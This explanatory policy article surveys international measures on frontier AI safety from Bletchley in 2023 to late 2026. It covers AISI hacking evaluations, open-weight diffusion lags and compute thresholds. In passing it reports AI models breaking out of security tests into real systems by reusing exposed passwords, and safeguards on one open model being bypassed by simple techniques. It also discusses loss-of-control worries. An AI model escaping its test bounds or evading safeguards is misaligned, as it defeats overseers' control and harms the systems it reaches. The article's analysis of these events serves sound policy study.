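# Rapid, targeted international action on the safety and security of frontier AI

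## What is meant by rapid, targeted international action on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer specialist questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have argued that these few models need their own international safety measures sooner than states can agree on general AI laws or treaties. Their proposals range from voluntary promises by companies, to tests by government institutes, to agreed limits on what anyone may build.

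The phrase is British. *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, a UK government press release of 24 August 2023, announced a meeting that would "agree a set of rapid, targeted measures" on AI safety. In it, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke of "the rapid international action we need". Ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

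### The Bletchley summit and its scope

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which explained the purpose of the meeting to participants and the public, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition is relative to the best current models, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better one, and a model at the frontier in 2023 has long since fallen behind. Officials admitted that they were still working out where the frontier lay.

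They also allowed for narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one task or a small set of tasks, because a few of those systems might be dangerous too.

Why these models? The government's answer was mostly about uncertainty. Models many times more powerful might arrive soon, even their builders sometimes could not predict what they would be able to do, and by default a wide range of people, hostile ones included, could get hold of them. On 4 September the UK government had published five objectives for the summit:

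- agree on what the risks of frontier AI are and why they call for action;
- start a continuing process of international collaboration, in support of national and international frameworks;
- work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer;
- find subjects for joint research, such as ways to evaluate models and new standards;
- show how safe development would let people around the world use AI for good.

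The objectives are modest for a meeting about possible catastrophe, because only the one on individual organisations directly concerns what a developer does with a model. The others concern understanding, process, research and publicity.

Officials then picked two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system's help. The officials' examples were biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The same ability can contribute to both risks. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is useful to criminals, and it could also use that skill to get around its developer's restrictions.

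The summit's main agenda did not include misinformation, bias and discrimination, or the mass automation of jobs. The government said that it did not mean to play these harms down, but that other bodies were already addressing them and a new summit should complement their work. Those bodies included the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Within Britain, the government pointed to its own white paper on AI regulation.

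Not everyone at Bletchley accepted this division of labour. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and some suggested that the wider social harms might be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights.

### What the Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries included both the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

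Much of the Declaration sets out a shared view of the risks. The signatories accepted that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of special concern. Their scope was slightly broader than the British plan's, since they included dangerous narrow systems in their description of frontier AI and listed disinformation among the risks that frontier systems might amplify.

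The commitments are softer. The signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their agenda is to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" in each country. They promised to support an international network of safety research, to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

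No state took on a duty to test a model, stop a release or let another state check its companies. The text sets no level of danger at which anyone must act, no limit on training, no penalty, and no date apart from the next meeting. The words "as appropriate" let each government judge when action is due, and the signatories stated that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law.

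In its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government called the Bletchley Declaration a "world-first agreement", and Sunak called it a landmark. The praise is fair as a description of who agreed, since the United States and China both signed the same warning, but it overstates what the declaration required anyone to do.

Participants discussed stronger ideas, which the Chair's Summary lists, but put them off to later summits in South Korea and France. Several people thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Another suggestion was that in some circumstances a model should be presumed dangerous, and its developer should have to prove it safe before deploying it. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its operators.

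On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed on a plan for testing new models, and the British government commissioned a report on the state of the science from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Targeted, rapid, international, guaranteed

A "targeted" measure is limited in both the systems and the people it applies to. A general AI law might cover software that sorts job applications or sets insurance prices, along with the thousands of firms that make or use it. Measures for the frontier apply to a handful of models and the companies that train them. When leaders discussed testing on 2 November 2023, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) listed ten company names, counting Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind separately. Governments can meet that many companies in one room. The drawback is that targeted measures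 leave out everything else, including older or smaller models that may still do harm.

"Rapid" measures are those that need no treaty or new statute, such as a company's published policy, a testing arrangement or a shared report. The Bletchley summit relied mainly on these for speed. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government welcomed voluntary measures that companies and states could adopt "at pace and on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology was still changing. There is a decent argument for this approach, since participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year, and few legislatures, let alone treaty conferences, work that fast. A binding rule might also have locked in a poor understanding of the risk.

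But nobody can enforce a voluntary measure against a company that changes its mind, and in Britain the interim has lasted three years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the country's testing body still has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such powers among the gaps in British regulation.

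"International", the loosest of the terms, means here that more than one state acts on a common basis, which may be as modest as a shared definition or as demanding as a shared limit. It does not require identical laws or the participation of every country. The case for it is that a model trained in one country can be used in any other, so the country where the harm happens may have no authority over the developer. At Bletchley, twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed that there was a problem, while ten countries and the EU took part in the testing plan, an early hint that wider participation may come at the expense of substance.

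"Guaranteeing" safety goes further than any of this. Governments often use the word "ensure", as the Declaration does repeatedly, but no government document has yet delivered a guarantee, and British experts doubt that anyone could give one now. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute as writing that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model always acts as its developers intend. The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes it as saying that present methods have "significant limitations".

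The next day Burnham asked for urgent international agreement all the same. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
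- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands.

Loss of control was one of two worries in 2023 and is now the central one. Burnham particularly fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Governments could achieve openness, incident reporting and outside checks by agreement, but making AI do what people want depends on a technical method that, according to the institute, does not exist yet.

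### The actors and their terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They are closest to the risk because they see a new model's abilities before anyone else and, in most cases, decide when to release it.

Much of what they and governments know about a model comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a series of hacking problems inside a sealed network and count how many it solves, or check whether it still follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier. At Bletchley the smaller group agreed that models should be tested both before and after release.

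Government testing institutes run their own evaluations. Britain launched the first at the summit as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that an American counterpart would work with it "in lockstep". Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

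The change of name reflects two overlapping ideas. Safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour or from the way people use it. Security means protecting models, and the systems around them, from theft, tampering and hostile use. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon is a safety measure. If a thief copies the model and trains the refusals away, the security failure has undone that safety measure.

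A thief would want the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so that they can watch for abuse and cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Participants at Bletchley were already divided over such models, which may carry special risks but also help innovation and outside scrutiny. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them.

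States have powers that companies and institutes lack, such as passing laws, controlling exports and signing international agreements. The states that matter most are those where frontier developers are based. Most of the leading companies are based in the United States, whose present government would rather work with them than regulate them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president publicly praised this approach in September 2026.

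The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum. Its AI Advisory Body was working on recommendations for global governance when the Bletchley summit met, and in September 2026 the Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued there against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

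### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing executive agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) published the same day. The order doesn't change existing statutes or regulations. It defines SI the way federal law already defined AI, roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set.

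The American term "Super Intelligence" covers every frontier model, but also systems such as spam filters. Elsewhere, "superintelligence", usually written as one word without capitals, refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. An American paper on Super Intelligence may therefore be about neither such an intellect nor frontier AI.

Usage varies even within the US government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a single State Department page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The meaning may change, since Trump also told Kratsios to draft a new legal definition of SI for Congress. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects members of Congress to ignore the term unless they mean a frontier model at or near superintelligence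 in the older sense.

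## Why treat the most advanced systems differently from the rest of AI?

The case for singling out frontier AI rests on five claims:

1. New dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models.
2. Nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training a model.
3. A few companies in a few countries build such models, so action is feasible.
4. The harm crosses borders, so no country can deal with it alone.
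5. Other developers need some months to catch up, which gives defenders a limited time to prepare.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating these models to protect public safety. The white paper came out that July, four months before the Bletchley summit. Its contributors worked at universities and think tanks, as well as at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

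Much of this was conjecture at the time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, noted that the AI agents of 2023 (models set up to take long series of actions on their own) struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. After three years of testing, it is now possible to check the claims, especially those about hacking, where the measurements are best.

### Do dangerous abilities appear first at the frontier?

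In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers short hacking puzzles and "The Last Ones", a much longer simulated attack on a company's network.

The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. Testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

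Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. So AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The model also failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", built around an industrial control system, although it got stuck on the office computers and never really reached the industrial part. A later version of Mythos solved that exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the technology news site The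 Decoder.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could use them to do.

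AISI's hacking tests support the first claim well, since the most capable models on them have always been closed ones from the leading developers. The tests don't show whether the same is true for biology or persuasion.

A model's danger also depends on its safeguards. The US standards agency NIST found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. A slightly weaker model may be more useful to a criminal than a frontier model if it answers questions that the frontier model refuses.

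### How far can anyone predict them?

According to the British discussion paper of 2023, researchers can forecast how much better a model will get at predicting the next word of a text when they train it with more computing power and data, and its average score across many tasks also rises fairly smoothly. Specific abilities are much harder to forecast. Developers have often failed to anticipate them, and users have sometimes been the first to find them, after release.

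Zero Energy, a cyber range that took five months to design, build and secure, is a recent example. The OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI has measured hacking ability since 2023, so few people outside the companies were better placed to predict how long the range would hold.

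Some of the surprise comes from the scoring, though, because a pass-or-fail test can hide steady progress. On The Last Ones, complete takeovers went from none to three in ten attempts, which looks like a sudden leap, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22.

Hacking ability as a whole also follows a fairly regular trend. In a study described by The Decoder, Lyptus Research rated 291 tasks by how long they take a person, then worked out how long a task each model could handle. That length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching roughly three hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The result depends heavily on how many tokens the model can use. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when given ten million tokens instead of two million.

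Governments can use a trend like that to plan for much stronger models next year, but not to predict which defence will fail or when. The second claim is therefore true of particular dangers but too strong for progress in general. Even limited to those dangers, it is a good reason to test each new model instead of relying on forecasts.

### Few developers, but more than one country

Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power. The British paper put the development cost of the best models of 2023 at tens of millions of pounds and projected that it would reach hundreds of millions or even billions. The hardware is concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

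So a handful of companies can make a difference. The closed models that set the records in AISI's tests are American, but the strongest open-weight models there come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An agreement among American developers alone might control a dangerous ability when it first appears, but would no longer control it within months. Action is feasible in that few parties need to agree, but two of the governments involved are rivals.

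Harm from advanced AI systems can cross borders. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before they had reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and anyone in any country can download GLM-5.3.

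That was a controlled test, however, and there is less evidence of actual damage. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, but experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The claim about borders is sound as a description of how far these abilities reach, but the evidence so far does not support it as a description of harm.

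### How long is the diffusion lag?

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability in cheap or open-weight models. It matters because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

AISI measures the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the older closed model whose results an open model matches, and counting the months between the two release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that require ten years' experience in security. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, a longer exercise, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These two gaps give AISI's range of four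 to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random redraws of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws.

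This rule is generous, since an open model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI gives two other reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models.

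Epoch AI has also built an index for hacking alone, on which GLM-5.3 scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Other recent estimates fall in much the same range:

| Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
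| NIST | General ability, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| NIST | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks and network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking, length of task | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with Anthropic's frontier model of June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference that could be chance with so few attempts. Neither model got through Zero Energy.

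AISI concluded that the lag has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable. In the Lyptus figures, the lag equals the time it takes for task length to double, so the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones. If both trends continue, that ratio will stay the same, but the steady lag is not good news because the open models of late 2027 will be several times as capable as those of 2026.

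### What can defenders do with those months?

Anthropic deliberately used the lag by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The paper came out five months after Mythos was announced, and its subject is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in criticising those safeguards, but the US government's testing centre had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities two weeks earlier.

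Defenders cannot use all of the lag. Most have no access to a restricted model, and those who do must still repair the flaws they find. The Firefox test also showed that a published fix can reveal a flaw to attackers before users have installed the update. Suppose a company waits one month for access to a frontier model, then needs three months to find flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs. It would have one month to spare if the lag were five months, and none if it were four.

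Falling costs shorten the useful period further. If a capability were expensive to run, few criminals could afford it even after somebody published the weights, and defenders would have more time. A full 100-million-token run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also made the least progress. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If its failures cost the same, an attacker with its three-in-ten success rate would spend roughly $140 per success, which would deter few attackers. According to Constantin, the median cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

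Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less compute than it used to, which lets more developers reach that level. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost as high on the same index, 148 against 150, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio is rough.

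Eventually, running a model with a given capability no longer requires a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's most advanced closed models in 2027.

### Objections to a focus on the frontier

The best-known criticism of the Bletchley summit's scope came two months before it opened. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society. They listed four kinds of harm that a safety regime could reasonably cover:

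- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications;
- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation;
- harm in the making of AI, such as poor working conditions and damage to the environment;
- changes to society as a whole, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies.

Critics argued that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing system. Governments would then, they said, focus on speculation and ignore overwhelming evidence of harm from AI already in use.

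The British government replied that other bodies were handling those harms. That is reasonable only if those bodies have comparable money and political attention, and a summit of world leaders tends to draw both away from them. The charge of speculation has become less convincing, at least for hacking, because models now do in tests what the summit's organisers feared they might. Davies and Birtwistle themselves welcomed public investment in understanding the newest systems, and they thought that testing before release and clearer accountability would help with many kinds of harm.

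Their other argument has held up better. They wrote that risk depends closely on where and how people use a system, not just on its technical ability. A model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting. They added that there was no agreed way to tell which models were at the frontier, and that the frontier is hard to regulate because it keeps moving. Anyone who sets a legal threshold has to solve this problem.

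If they are right about context, most damage may come from ordinary systems in wide use. Recent events in cybersecurity partly support this. Horne blamed the coming rise in attacks on weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", and said AI had not invented new ways to attack. When AI models broke out of security tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better security routines would reduce the damage from old and new models alike. But Horne also stressed that attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable, and frontier models make that scale possible. Testing these models gives warning of what ordinary attackers will be able to do some months later.

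A focus on the frontier might also favour large firms. They can afford the lawyers and testers that new rules require, and they help make the case for those rules, as the authorship of the 2023 white paper shows. A restricted release like Project Glasswing also lets one company decide which defenders get help first. The usual reply is that rules for the frontier apply to the richest developers and not to small ones. That is true while frontier models stay expensive, but as training costs fall, a fixed rule would begin to apply to smaller companies too.

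Defenders of open-weight models add that smaller organisations need powerful tools of their own. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in the incident involving OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points seem right, which is a reason to give trusted defenders early access rather than publish every capability at once.

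Finally, danger may arise inside a company before it releases anything. The models that reached real systems during tests came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Martin describes these tests as security evaluations, not attacks by customers. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public launch, so the model could already break into Zero Energy before it was released. Measures that begin at release would come too late for such dangers, which strengthens the case for watching frontier developers, because only they hold unreleased models of this kind. A list of the best public models may also miss the most capable ones.

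The evidence supports testing frontier models first, starting before release, and using the following months to fix the problems the tests reveal. It does not justify ending the monitoring of a model once a better one appears. GLM-5.3 was never at the overall frontier, and most of the people who might misuse a capability are only just getting access to it four to seven months after it appears at the frontier.

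## How can a rule or agreement say which systems count as frontier?

A rule or agreement on frontier AI needs a test that developers can use, preferably before training begins, to determine whether its duties apply to them. The UK's 2023 definition, models that match or exceed today's best, was good enough for a summit, but a court could not fine a company under it unless someone first decided which models are the best and how close counts as a match.

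A rule or agreement can define frontier systems in four main ways: by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, by what the finished model can do, by the company's size or spending, or by how the model ranks against the current leading model. Most existing laws use more than one of these.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | In force |
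| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model above 10^25 operations has them, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. In California, the compute threshold defines a frontier model, and the revenue test identifies the "large frontier developers". These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.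 The New York revenue figure comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Counting the operations

For models of the usual design, a standard approximation gives the training compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the number used per token.

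Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13) takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is almost ten times the EU threshold and 4% below California's.

That 4% is smaller than the uncertainty about which computation to count. The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward it for solving problems. California's law counts both, plus any later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that everything after pretraining takes 10 to 20% of a model's total compute. The example model would then use between 1.07 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so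 California's law would cover it.

In other cases, it is harder to decide which compute counts. Developers often train on text that another model wrote, and a law has to settle whether to include the compute used to write it. It also has to settle how to count training runs that fail partway and restart from an earlier point. A model that went on learning after release would have no clear end to its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but each in many ways, which gives companies an incentive to choose whichever answer keeps a model just under the threshold.

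A bigger problem is that the same ability takes less compute every year, because developers find better algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. If that continued, a developer could match the example model after one year with 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold but still above the EU's. After two years, the developer would need 2.7 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

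The estimates vary a lot. Earlier work by Ho and colleagues, on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, found a gain of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fitted a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, included the training that comes after pretraining, and got 16- to 60-fold. For the example model, the choice matters this much:

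| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it drops below the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 7 months |

So even on the slowest estimate, developers could train a model of this ability below the EU line within about two years. Something similar has probably happened already. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 falls between the two lines, while Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched it within six months, falls below both.

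### How many frontier models does 10^26 miss?

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently outsiders could only guess at it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that many used considerably less (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

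The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. Kaplan's statement therefore proves that the laws of California and New York miss some models that were pushing the frontier when they came out, but not that they miss the very best Claude models. That is already a serious problem for a test meant to define the frontier, and it is likely to grow. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, is the fullest account of the article. It reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

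Anthropic supported SB 53 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

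David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The gap appears to be under tenfold for at least some frontier models, based on Kaplan's figure.

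Still, Sacks has a point about start-ups. Suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Plenty of start-ups could raise $14 million, and the price will fall as chips improve. A rule that used 10^25 operations as its only test would cover many companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers.

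### Why count compute at all?

The best argument for defining frontier systems by compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a government can ask for a risk assessment in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, acknowledges that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But people often discover those capabilities only after training, or even after release, and by then somebody may have stolen the model.

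A compute threshold also puts little burden on developers. They already plan their compute, and a training run below the threshold needs no further paperwork. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, each doing one or two a year, which would have kept the burden on everyone else close to zero.

Belfield conceded that the paper's proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, which has now happened to a fair extent. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating data. But the link between a model's ability and the number of operations in its own training run has weakened.

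Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time rather than stay fixed, so that it would keep covering only a few of the largest systems. But to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, it would have to fall by about sixfold a year, according to the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so no single number can do both.

Compute could still serve as a first filter, because a filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Examining a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one. That is a reason to set the compute threshold low and attach light duties to it, such as telling the government about a planned training run, and to use some other test before heavier duties apply.

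### Testing what the model can do

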